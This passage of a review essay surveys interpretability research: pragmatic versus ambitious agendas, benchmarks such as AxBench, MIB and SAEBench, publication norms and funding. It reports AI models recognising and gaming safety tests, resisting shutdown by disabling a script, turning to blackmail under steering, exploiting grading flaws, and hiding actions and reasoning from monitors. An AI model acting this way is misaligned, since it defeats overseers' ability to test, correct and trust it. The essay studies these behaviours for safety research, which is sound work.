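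The history claim is true almost by definition for questions about why a model acquired a behaviour, and Mayr's distinction and the argument of Biderman and colleagues both support it there. It fails for questions about how a model produces an output. If someone typed the weights 2.1 and 2.3 into an untrained copy of the toy model, the copy would make the same mistakes through the same mechanism, despite having no training history. Saphra's argument still applies in practice, because researchers can't simply identify a mechanism by looking at millions of weights. When several interpretations fit a finished network, its history can help them choose. Trott similarly treats a model's history as one part of a web of evidence in which no single method is decisive.

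The order claim is hardest to reject in its weakest form, which is that researchers need at least a rough description of a behaviour before they can identify the mechanism behind it, because a mechanism is always a mechanism for something. Krakauer and colleagues also make a good case for a more careful description, but their argument doesn't require a complete one. History doesn't have to come before mechanism either. Nanda and colleagues could trace how the addition circuit grew only because they had already worked out the algorithm in the finished network.

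## Should understanding come before useful applications?

Whether understanding should come before applications affects what researchers choose to work on. Researchers in ambitious interpretability aim to explain all or nearly all of how a network computes, and expect useful applications to follow. Those in pragmatic interpretability choose problems by their practical importance and test progress on measurable tasks, even if most of the model remains unexplained.

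Neel Nanda has worked on both understanding and applications. Nanda helped work out how a small network adds numbers and went on to lead a team at Google DeepMind. The team announced in December 2025 that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer models completely. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team, which had long tried to break models down into understandable components, now focuses more on work likely to help with safety within 18 months.

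### Why the DeepMind team changed course

Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that models had become more interesting to study, because researchers could now observe behaviours that had mostly been hypothetical. By 2025, some models recognised tests, exploited flaws in their grading or resisted shutdown.

The team worked on sparse autoencoders for much of 2024, but the results were disappointing. At first it measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt a model's activations from a given number of active features. The error fell but remained substantial, and nobody knew how low it had to be for the features to become useful.

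The team learned more once it tested the autoencoders on practical tasks. Its prediction that a classifier built on their features would handle unfamiliar data better was mostly wrong. But autoencoders were good at finding things nobody was looking for, such as features that indicate whether a model can recall facts about a person or place. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) reports that simpler tools do better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

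The team now recommends that a project have a "North Star" and a proxy task. The North Star is an intermediate goal that would contribute to a good outcome from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities across most intellectual work. The proxy task is something researchers can measure on today's models to track progress toward that goal. For example, if the North Star is to find hidden goals in future AI systems, researchers could train a model to have a hidden goal and see whether other researchers who don't know the goal can find it.

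Another project started from the problem that training data can contain a misleading cue that nobody can remove. As a proxy task, the researchers trained a model on data in which every example contained such a cue, and tried to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. After several failed attempts, they succeeded by removing the directions for unwanted concepts from the model's activations during fine-tuning.

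A proxy task can also mislead. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that picks up only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. It could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. The team therefore advises researchers to keep asking whether success on the task would convince them that they were closer to the North Star.

### Steering a model that recognised its tests

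The team's main example comes from Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. But the model had become much better at recognising tests, and it deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass them.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded with a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour. As Nanda describes it, they took the activations for a prompt like "you're in a test" and subtracted those for a prompt like "you are talking to a real user":

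v = h(test) − h(real user)

They then subtracted this vector from the activations while the model took its tests:

new h = h − c·v

Here c is the steering strength. With steering, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. A single pair of prompts was enough to produce the steering vector, even though nobody had identified the circuit that recognises tests. Sparse autoencoder features, which had taken years of work to develop, did no better.

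The 8% is hard to interpret because the vector may also contain something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting the vector could cause the misbehaviour instead of revealing it. The DeepMind team doubts that this happened but considers it an important possibility to check. The chosen vector led the model to blackmail, but several others that also stopped it from mentioning that it was in a test did not. Researchers can ignore such differences if they only want to know whether steering changes behaviour, but to say how the model would behave outside a test, they need to know more about what each vector does.

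### How much room is left for curiosity?

The pragmatic approach allows projects to start without a proxy task. The DeepMind team suggests choosing a setting that resembles future systems in important ways, following one's curiosity for about two weeks, and then looking for a task that could confirm the result. If there isn't one, researchers should usually move on.

One such project compared a reasoning model, trained to work through problems at length, with the base model it came from. Their predictions differed most at the beginnings of certain sentences, such as those starting with *Wait*, where the reasoning model goes back to reconsider. The base model could also backtrack but was bad at judging when to do so. To test this, the researchers let the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning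 model's performance, which fits the finding that fine-tuning often builds on mechanisms produced in pretraining.

For research on how mechanisms form, the most restrictive part of this advice is the choice of setting. The team's list of promising settings includes what models learn during fine-tuning but leaves out toy models and tiny language models, because their quirks may not carry over to the most capable models. Under this advice, projects on small models need a more convincing justification. Much of the best evidence on induction heads, grokking and the local learning coefficient comes from such models.

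Lindsey takes a looser approach, and finds objective tasks useful for confirming a result but not for guiding the research that leads to it. The steering project began with curiosity about what would happen if Claude believed it was in real use. Another project began with the question of what the "Assistant" character in a chatbot is. It took a month or two to find a direction in the activations that corresponds to this character, and the practical question of whether holding the model to that direction makes it harder to manipulate came only later. A strict two-week limit might have ended the project. The DeepMind team accepts this exception because Lindsey's group has early access to new models, where discoveries are easier to make, and unusually good judgement about what to pursue.

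### The case for basic work first

Lee Sharkey argued in 2023 that interpretability methods were still too weak to apply, which is a reason to improve them first. The steering of Sonnet 4.5 is a counterexample to the general claim, since a very crude method was useful. The argument is stronger for tasks that require ruling something out. Researchers can find a hidden goal by understanding only the part of a model that contains it, but to show that there is none, they would have to account for every part that could contain one.

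Soon after DeepMind's announcement, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the ambitious approach in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao argues that when several hypotheses fit the same behaviour, knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is going on. The uncertainty about the 8% is one such case.

Gao also cites progress towards circuits that are simpler and more faithful to the model's real computation. OpenAI's researchers have trained transformers in which most of the weights are zero, so that each part connects to few others and the circuits for simple tasks are small. But sparser models are less capable than denser ones of the same size.

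Small circuits can also be misleading. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* presents evidence that the pruning method used to extract them can find circuits that the original model did not use. Earlier studies found that similar methods can make even an image model with random weights perform well. The search for bigram subnetworks had the same problem. So ambitious work also needs demanding tests, though these need not be tests of usefulness.

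Simon and colleagues make a different case for basic research. In April 2026 they argued that a scientific theory of deep learning, which they call "learning mechanics", is emerging. They hope it will let researchers derive a network's internal representations, final weights and performance from a mathematical description of training. Mechanistic interpretability would then describe the structures in a network and learning mechanics could help explain why they form, much as physics can help explain what biology describes.

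Their evidence includes networks with exact solutions, such as deep linear ones; simplified limits, such as networks of infinite width; and simple empirical laws, such as the one relating loss to model size. Researchers have also learned to separate the effects of some training settings from the rest of the process, and quite different networks often develop similar representations. Unlike with most complex systems, researchers know the equation for every update and can record every weight, so neural networks are hard to understand because they are complex, not because information is missing.

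However, the theory mostly describes averages and other coarse statistics. It could describe these perfectly without explaining why a particular attention head copies text or why a model gives in to its users. Simon and colleagues also expect the theory to fail in many small or specially constructed cases. Their historical examples do not support putting theory first, because steam engines helped motivate thermodynamics and aeroplanes helped motivate aerodynamic theory. In both cases the theory then led to better machines, which is a good reason to develop theory alongside applications.

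### Do measured tasks crowd out understanding?

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post replying to the DeepMind team, argues that researchers cannot pursue both understanding and a better score for long. Looking inside a model takes extra work, and a pragmatic project must compete with methods that skip it. Projects that teach researchers something about the model but don't improve the score will tend to disappear. The post therefore recommends committing to one aim or the other.

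Its example is a language model that describes another model's activations in words. These descriptions may help researchers detect when the other model represents its situation as a test. But the descriptions can also include content that is not in the activations, and nobody can trace a description back to the part of the activations that led to it. A good score on a monitoring task would not solve either problem.

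The pragmatists answer that researchers who work without such tasks easily deceive themselves. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects evidence for this. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many places in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. The same can happen in interpretability. If a researcher tests 30,000 features for a connection with lying, and each unrelated feature has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing, about 30 will pass by luck.

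Méloux and colleagues note that saliency maps, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, stating how uncertain it is, and testing it against explicit alternatives. This supports the demand for objective tests but not the demand that every test have a practical use, since a correct prediction about a two-layer transformer protects researchers from fooling themselves just as well as a better lie detector does.

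The DeepMind team accepts much of this. If a project aims at understanding, its proxy task can be a prediction that might turn out false, such as what a change to the prompt will do. The remaining disagreement is about which phenomena are worth studying. The team grants that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it there should be. Their recommendation is only for the next researcher who chooses a project. The team believes that basic research attracts more people than its value justifies, because they enjoy it, but admits that it is hard to tell whether too many people work on ambitious reverse-engineering.

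### Use-inspired basic research

*Interpretability Should Prioritise Use-Inspired Basic Research for AI Safety*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, proposes a way to combine the two approaches. It borrows from the political scientist Donald Stokes, who objected to placing all research on a single line from basic to applied. Stokes asked two separate questions, whether researchers seek fundamental understanding and whether they have a use in mind:

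| | No particular use in mind | A use in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks fundamental understanding | Niels Bohr's work on the structure of the atom | Louis Pasteur's work on microbes, prompted by problems such as spoilage and disease |
| Does not seek fundamental understanding | Roger Tory Peterson's field guide to birds | Thomas Edison's work on electric lighting |

In interpretability, working out how a small network adds numbers is research aimed at understanding, like Bohr's work on the atom. Subtracting a vector to make a safety test work again is research aimed at a practical result, like Edison's. A catalogue of what each neuron responds to, compiled without a hypothesis or an application, would be closer to Peterson's field guides to birds.

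Research on "unlearning", which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, is a recent example of Pasteur's kind of research. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the neurons of models before and after various unlearning methods lowered their scores on cybersecurity questions. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. This is a finding about mechanisms, and developers can also learn from it that a low score after unlearning does not make a model safe.

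The hope in the ICML paper is that such research will produce solutions that work in new situations, along with knowledge of where they should fail. The steering of Sonnet 4.5 lacks this. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* also looks for a middle way, arguing that the pragmatic and ambitious approaches each get something important right and miss something. But Stokes's scheme sorts research by the researchers' goals, which may differ from what they achieve. Funders and students cannot use it to tell which basic questions will turn out to be useful.

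### What each approach has delivered

Ambitious interpretability has met its own standard only in small networks. The account of how a small network does modular addition is nearly complete, but no comparable account exists for a large language model. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

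Hilton was responding to a more hopeful claim by Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire. Cammarata had re-examined a neuron in an early image classifier that responds to both cats and cars, and concluded that it detects a V shape found in both. Such neurons are a standard reason for thinking that networks are hopelessly tangled, and Cammarata suggests that researchers may have misread many other structures in a similar way. Christopher Potts called the argument little more than a hunch, and Nanda found it interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture. Reinterpreting one neuron in an image classifier is weak evidence about language models, though Cammarata and colleagues have promised technical results on those.

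Shone and Dunlap tested single neurons in language models on practical tasks. The neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but generally better than a keyword search. They steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Basic research into whether single neurons have readable meanings therefore led fairly directly to useful tools, though these are not clearly better than existing ones.

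Basic research has also had unplanned uses. Potts points out that the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, a type of recurrent network. Research on the internals of image transformers led to the addition of "register" tokens, which improve performance by giving the network spare room for intermediate results. Both advances made models more capable, but not necessarily safer.

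Learning mechanics has also had a few practical successes, including rules for dividing a computing budget between model size and data, and ways to transfer training settings from small models to large ones. But Simon and colleagues say the theory still plays little role in everyday practice. Research on individual mechanisms is judged by whether it explains and predicts how they form, and it has done this best for induction heads and small networks trained on arithmetic.

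Pragmatic interpretability has produced useful results faster. The DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether finishing its maths problems took priority. When the team made clear in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they did not need to look at its activations. But some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt, so confusion did not explain the behaviour in every model.

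The approach also has to meet a harder standard, because its proxy tasks are supposed to prepare researchers for future models. The simplest method in the Gemini investigation may work less well on newer ones. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team gives this as a reason to develop monitors that read activations, and it continues to do basic research on how models think and generalise. When a model writes down less of its reasoning, pragmatic researchers need more of the kind of knowledge that ambitious researchers have been seeking.

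### When AI systems do the research

AI agents can now carry out parts of interpretability research. In 2025 the DeepMind team counted it as a success that researchers had made some investigations systematic enough to hand over to agents. Barez and colleagues treat automated interpretability as a separate research orientation from the pragmatic and ambitious ones.

The neuron experiments give some idea of what agents do well. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons for a task using either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search, working from automated descriptions and the passages that activated each neuron most. No person could read this material for every neuron in a large model, and the chosen neurons were good enough for steering and auditing.

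Agents are less dependable when people have to rely on the agents' own accounts of what they did. Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. An agent's written reasoning may not reveal such behaviour. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning does not reliably describe what happens inside a model, and recommends checking it against the model's internal mechanisms.

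Automation could make proxy tasks more attractive, because an agent can try many methods and keep whichever scores best. But it also makes the weaknesses of those tasks more serious. The more methods an agent tries, the more likely one is to succeed by luck or by exploiting a flaw in the task, as the lie detector did.

AI agents may affect basic research mainly by making it faster. The DeepMind team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and gives extra weight to the possibility that AGI is only two to five years away. If agents can do a decade of basic research in a year, these short timelines are less of a reason to avoid it. But the same speedup could also be a reason to leave basic research to future AI systems and concentrate on pragmatic work now to make those systems trustworthy. Both arguments depend on agents being able to choose worthwhile questions and recognise a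 good explanation, which is harder than improving a score.

For both kinds of research, people need ways to check agents' work without relying on the agents' own reports. For a proxy task, they can keep some test cases hidden until the agent has settled on a method. For a proposed mechanism, they can require the agent to predict the effect of an ablation before anyone runs it, and then run the ablation themselves.

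## How do benchmarks and publication standards affect what is studied?

Researchers are more likely to use hidden test cases and advance predictions if conferences and colleagues reward them for it. Two position papers from 2026 criticize the current rewards for different reasons. Biderman and colleagues argue that most AI research tries to make models score well on benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing results, and that this focus is "a major blocker" to scientific theories. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues argue that interpretability suffers because it has no agreed measure of success. They say that conferences accept papers for their new methods without asking whether those methods are useful, and that reviewers may dismiss practical demonstrations as "merely engineering".

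The papers by Biderman and colleagues and by Orgad and colleagues are compatible, and Fazl Barez and Naomi Saphra co-wrote both. Biderman and colleagues mostly use "benchmarks" to mean tests of models, which a model can pass without anyone learning why it passed. Orgad and colleagues want better tests of the methods that explain models. But researchers could also optimise for those tests without learning much.

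Biecek, Longo and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for Model Science*, describe a "benchmark treadmill". Researchers optimise for a test until models can pass it without the ability it was meant to measure, then move on to a new test. For example, some models that scored very well at detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays were often detecting signs of a particular hospital, such as medical devices. Biecek and colleagues add that interest in a model drops once another overtakes it. This is a particular problem for research on training, which depends on older models with public checkpoints.

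### Steering and detecting concepts

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared ways to make a model write about a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and ways to detect the concept in text. They tested 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in each of two Gemma 2 models. A language model rated every steered answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

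score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero. A method therefore can't do well by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" over and over. These were some of the average results:

| Method | Steering | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
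| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a random text containing the concept above a random text without it. Prompting steered the model best, and fine-tuning also beat the interpretability methods. The linear probe detected concepts very well but was almost useless for steering, so a direction that detects a concept may have little effect on the model's output.

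The sparse autoencoders did badly partly because of their labels. AxBench used automatic descriptions to match features to concepts. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the features instead, the detection score rose to 0.917, but steering did not improve. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) matched features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept only the best matches. With tags from several of the sites, the features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but worse than prompting.

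This comparison probably overstates how well the autoencoders did relative to LoRA, because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from the original concepts. Prompting also did better on the new concepts, which suggests that they were easier. The scoring is imperfect too, since the language model sometimes gave a concept score of zero to text that was clearly about the concept.

### Locating circuits and intermediate values

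Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms. To test a method for finding circuits, they have it rank the connections in a model by importance. They keep the top 0.1%, then 0.2% and so on, and replace the activations everywhere else with ones from a different input. For each size of circuit, they calculate

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

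Here m is how much higher the model scores the right answer than the answer that would be right for the other input. If m is 4 for the whole model, 3 for the circuit and 0 when nothing is kept, the faithfulness is 0.75.

MIB has one score for average faithfulness, where higher is better, and another for the average distance from a faithfulness of 1, where lower is better. A method can do well on one and badly on the other. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used MIB. One entry reached an average faithfulness of 2.43 on GPT-2 when the task was to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. Its circuits thus preferred the right name more than twice as strongly as the whole model did, presumably because they left out components that work against it. Such a circuit shows which components help the model choose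 the right name, but it describes the model's behavior poorly.

That entry combined several ways of ranking connections. Another entry discarded connections whose effect was positive in some samples and negative in others. This second entry did well on most tasks, but on multiple-choice questions with Llama 3.1 its distance score was 0.45, worse than the 0.09 of a simple existing method.

MIB also tests whether a method can find where a model stores an intermediate value, such as the carried one in 17 + 25. Researchers replace the features that supposedly hold this value with the same features from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry from the units. The model should then answer 32 instead of 42. Directions trained for this purpose did best overall, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons. But even with the trained directions, Gemma 2 gave the expected sum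 only 31% of the time and Llama 3.1 only 54%, averaged over layers. The directions may have missed the carried one, or these models may not add the way people do on paper.

### Comparing sparse autoencoders

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) scored more than 200 sparse autoencoders on eight measures, including the usual one, how accurately they rebuild activations. In one test, a researcher tries to make a model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer that Parisians speak French. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn nested sets of features, were slightly worse at rebuilding activations but much better at separating concepts. Autoencoders that rebuilt activations more accurately were therefore not reliably better for other uses.

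In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), David Chanin, a co-author of *SAEBench*, checked six of its tests and found that two could give lower scores the longer an autoencoder trained. At one setting, one of these two tests gave an average score of 0.094, and its scores varied so much between runs on the same autoencoder that a difference of up to 0.083 between two autoencoders could be due to chance.

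Chanin also trained four similar versions of one autoencoder with three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 measurements reliably distinguished the versions, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several others, the best-scoring version was different for each seed. Researchers typically publish small improvements of this kind, so some of the reported progress may be noise. The most reliable test used 113 datasets, up from five in its original version.

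### Predicting whether a correct answer is robust

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposed a competition on olympiad mathematics with more capable models. Entrants receive a problem, a model that solves it and a type of change, such as new side lengths for a triangle. They must predict whether the model will still usually be right when the problem is changed in this way. The organisers can determine the correct prediction by running the model on many variants, and they score entries by accuracy.

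In early tests, a probe scored 58% and a classifier based on the model's confidence scored 69%, where guessing would give 50%. The margins of error were wide, at about 8 and 10 percentage points. The classifier's result shows that an entrant could do well without identifying a mechanism.

### Would a finding about training earn a better score?

Aoyama and colleagues' formula for when induction heads form is one of the most accurate predictions about how mechanisms develop, but none of these benchmarks measures that kind of prediction. AxBench and SAEBench test directions and autoencoders, so knowledge of training would improve a score only if it helped someone find a better direction or build a better autoencoder.

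MIB's organisers use only models that get at least 75% of a task's questions right, though the benchmark could in principle score circuits at every checkpoint. This threshold makes sense if the aim is to explain an ability the model has. But it would exclude the checkpoints at which most of the circuit formed in the network that learned modular addition, because test accuracy had not yet risen.

The mathematics competition is more open to such findings, since entrants may use any evidence that improves their predictions. The organisers plan to provide a baseline that uses training data to estimate how much an answer depends on memorisation, but most developers of leading models do not publish their training data.

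A benchmark for research on training could release a model's early checkpoints, hide the later ones and score predictions about which mechanisms will form. This would test the predictive ability that Biderman and colleagues ask for, although a curve fitted to previous training runs could still get the best score.

### The missing answer key

Researchers would ideally check a proposed mechanism by comparing it with the true one. They can train a model to use a particular circuit, but methods that work on such an artificial model may fail on others. If they train a model in the ordinary way, nobody knows the true mechanism.

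MIB includes both kinds of model. Mueller and colleagues trained one to complete sentences with the right name using a circuit they had chosen. They could then calculate the probability that a method ranks a connection inside the circuit above one outside it. For GPT-2, which learned the task in ordinary training, they could only measure how closely the proposed circuits matched the model's behaviour:

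| Method | Chosen circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Patching each connection separately | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Fast approximation, using average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Fast approximation, using activations from another input | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |

Patching each connection separately did worse than random on the artificial model but was the best of these methods on GPT-2. The benchmark's designers suggest that its results may be uneven because the method is slow and was therefore run on fewer examples. The artificial model may also be a poor guide to GPT-2, or the wrong circuits may score well on GPT-2. These explanations are hard to tell apart because the true circuit for GPT-2 is unknown.

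To address a similar problem, Chanin used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. At some settings, one of the two faulty tests gave lower scores to autoencoders that had recovered the features better. But artificial features have no meaning that words could describe, so this method can't check tests that rely on a language model's description of a feature.

Small networks trained on arithmetic are a useful compromise because researchers know which algorithms some of them learned in ordinary training. But researchers found these algorithms using some of the same methods they would want to test.

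Another option is to treat published circuits as the answer key. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tried this with an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1. They gave it the components of circuits from six earlier analyses and asked it to work out what each component did. GPT-5 then compared its descriptions with the published ones. The agent did fairly well, but the comparison had several problems:

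- The published answer could be wrong. Tigges and colleagues had described one head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. On 150 ordinary texts, that token received the most attention only 42% of the time.
- Claude had memorised at least one of the circuits. It could list the heads and their functions without running an experiment. Its accuracy did fall when the researchers replaced most of the experimental data with shuffled results, so it was not relying on memory alone.
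- The score ignored how the agent reached its answer. A simpler system that interpreted a fixed set of results in one go did about as well as the agent, which designed its own experiments and tested its hypotheses on new prompts.

Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. Groups of heads that experts had identified scored much better than random groups. But the test checks only whether the heads are grouped correctly, so an agent could pass even if it described their function wrongly.

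### Judging research by what people can do with it

Orgad and colleagues would avoid some of these problems by also judging interpretability by its "actionability", meaning whether its findings help people make decisions outside interpretability. They ask how precisely a paper describes the action it recommends and how well it has tested that action. A new way to steer a model, for instance, should compete with prompting and fine-tuning, not only with other interpretability methods. (The proxy tasks of the DeepMind team serve a similar purpose.)

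Some of Orgad and colleagues' criteria would suit research on how mechanisms form. For example, they ask whether a finding holds across seeds, architectures and model sizes, which researchers have already tested for induction heads. But practical value may take time to appear. Orgad and colleagues count induction heads as a success because the heads influenced the design of Mamba, a use nobody could have demonstrated when Olsson and colleagues published their study in 2022. David Bau has defended curiosity-driven research, arguing that nobody can predict which techniques will be useful. Orgad and colleagues agree that exploratory work is necessary and do not want every paper to be actionable, but a reviewer who applied their checklist strictly could still reject a future study like that of Olsson and colleagues.

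As evidence that interpretability has had little practical effect, they cite a 2024 study by their co-author Marius Mosbach and others. It found that other researchers do cite interpretability papers, but mostly for their concepts. In most citations, researchers do not credit the papers with a change to training, architecture or evaluation. But citations can miss practical influence, because companies do not publish everything they do.

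### What conferences publish

The best numbers on publication come from Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*. They searched the abstracts of 2023 and 2024 papers from three leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, for words such as *interpretability*. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then selected the papers mainly about explaining models and answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each. Of the 617 papers, 77% proposed a new method, 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve, and 11% included a study with users.

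To check the language model, the researchers answered 25 randomly chosen questions themselves and agreed with it on 22, or 88%. With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be between about 70% and 96%. The model's errors matter most for the small percentages. If it wrongly answered yes for 12% of papers without a formal definition, the reported share would be 12% even if no paper had one. Errors affect the finding about new methods less. With a 12% error rate in both directions, the true share would be about 86%.

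Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that the field has been developing methods before deciding what they are for. They consider the objection that deep learning also advanced through trial and error, with theory coming later, but answer that deep learning had benchmarks that showed which methods worked, whereas explainability has nothing comparable. Their conclusion supports Orgad and colleagues' diagnosis. However, Moshkovitz and colleagues mainly criticize methods that promise useful explanations, and they exempt research on models' internals that aims at scientific understanding.

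They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Eighteen had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 because it was popular and only 10 because rigorous research supported it. Fifteen did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, yet 26 said explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. People who found the methods useful may have been more willing to respond. Most respondents had used feature attribution, which estimates how much each part of an input affected the output, so the survey provides little evidence about research on circuits.

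None of this shows that benchmarks or publication standards caused researchers to choose one topic over another. Reviewers may favour new methods, but researchers may also prefer inventing them, and these conferences attract people who do. The audit covered only published papers, so it can't show whether reviewers rejected work on theory or training more often than other work.

Interpretability benchmarks may not yet be popular enough to change what researchers study. The competition based on MIB attracted four teams. Štefánik and colleagues expected 20 to 40 strong entries to their contest, even though it builds on an ordinary mathematics contest that over 4,000 teams had entered. The DeepMind team turned away from sparse autoencoders after its own practical tests. Grants and company priorities may matter more than any of these benchmarks.

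## Who pays for the research, and how does that affect its direction?

Interpretability is a small field, so a handful of funders could plausibly change what it studies. In Goodfire's 2025 essay *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Eric Ho guesses that fewer than 150 people worldwide work in the field full time. AI companies, investors, philanthropies and governments pay for this work. Most want tools that make AI systems safer or more reliable, but several also pay for basic research, and the UK government has asked in some detail for research on training.

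### What companies ask for

AI companies employ some of the best-known interpretability teams and openly seek practical results. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wrote that the company aimed to reach the point where interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also planned to use interpretability commercially, especially in industries that value explanations of decisions. One of his examples is mortgage lending, where the law requires explanations and so rules out models that nobody can explain.

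Anthropic also invests in interpretability startups. Goodfire, which is venture-backed, wants to explain, debug and design AI models. It hopes to trace bad behaviour back to the training data that caused it and to give developers finer control over what a model learns. It also looks for scientific discoveries in models trained on data such as DNA sequences.

Martian, another interpretability company, offers a $1 million prize for research, with a focus on models that write code. It wants methods that beat simple alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning. But it also considers the field's mathematical foundations badly underfunded, and it invites studies of which circuits recur across models and why. An account of how training produces those circuits could explain why they recur, though Martian does not single out training as a topic.

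Companies also pool money for outside researchers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports 11 grants worth more than $5 million from an industry-backed fund. The grants came from calls for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, synthetic content and tests of AI agents, none of which requires studying how mechanisms form.

### What philanthropies ask for

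The largest philanthropic funder in this area is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) records a $16.6 million funding round that Open Philanthropy recommended in April 2022. The interpretability researchers the round supported included David Bau, who has defended curiosity-driven research, and Surya Ganguli, who helped solve the equations that describe how linear networks train.

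*UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* (2025), an article in the news outlet Transformer, estimated that Open Philanthropy, Transformer's main funder, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in the previous year. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) then announced about $40 million in funding over five months, with grants typically between $50,000 and $5 million. The £15 million, $12 million and $40 million totals cover different sets of topics, so they do not show how spending on interpretability changed.

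Open Philanthropy's 2025 call listed 21 research areas and marked eight as favourites. One favourite was applying interpretability to useful tasks, such as steering models and finding inputs that make them misbehave. Another was using a model's internals to estimate how often it would do something rare and harmful. Research on how internal structure develops during training came under the theory of what networks tend to learn, which was not a favourite. Toy models were not a favourite either. Open Philanthropy said that the list leaned towards areas its staff knew well and was not an objective ranking.

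In its guidance for applicants, Coefficient Giving suggested studying how complicated circuits can arise from a series of small gradient steps, and using theory to predict which structures will form. It required theoretical projects to avoid assumptions that fail in real networks, and it preferred experiments to mathematics wherever an experiment could settle the question. The call prioritized practical applications, but researchers studying how circuits form in small networks could also apply.

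Schmidt Sciences, which paid for the review by Sharkey and colleagues, opened two relevant calls in 2026. *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* offered between $300,000 and $1 million per project for new ways to detect and reduce deceptive behaviour in models, which is an applied aim. *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* was broader, with grants of either up to $1 million or $1 million to more than $5 million for research that helps people understand, predict and control the risks of advanced systems. Research on training could fit under "predict".

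### The UK's call for research on training

The clearest request for research on training comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Its *Learning Theory*, part of the agenda for a fund called the Alignment Project, argues that without a theory of training, developers are building advanced AI by trial and error. If they could forecast that a run was likely to produce a scheming model, they could intervene before the model did any harm and before they had paid for the rest of the run.

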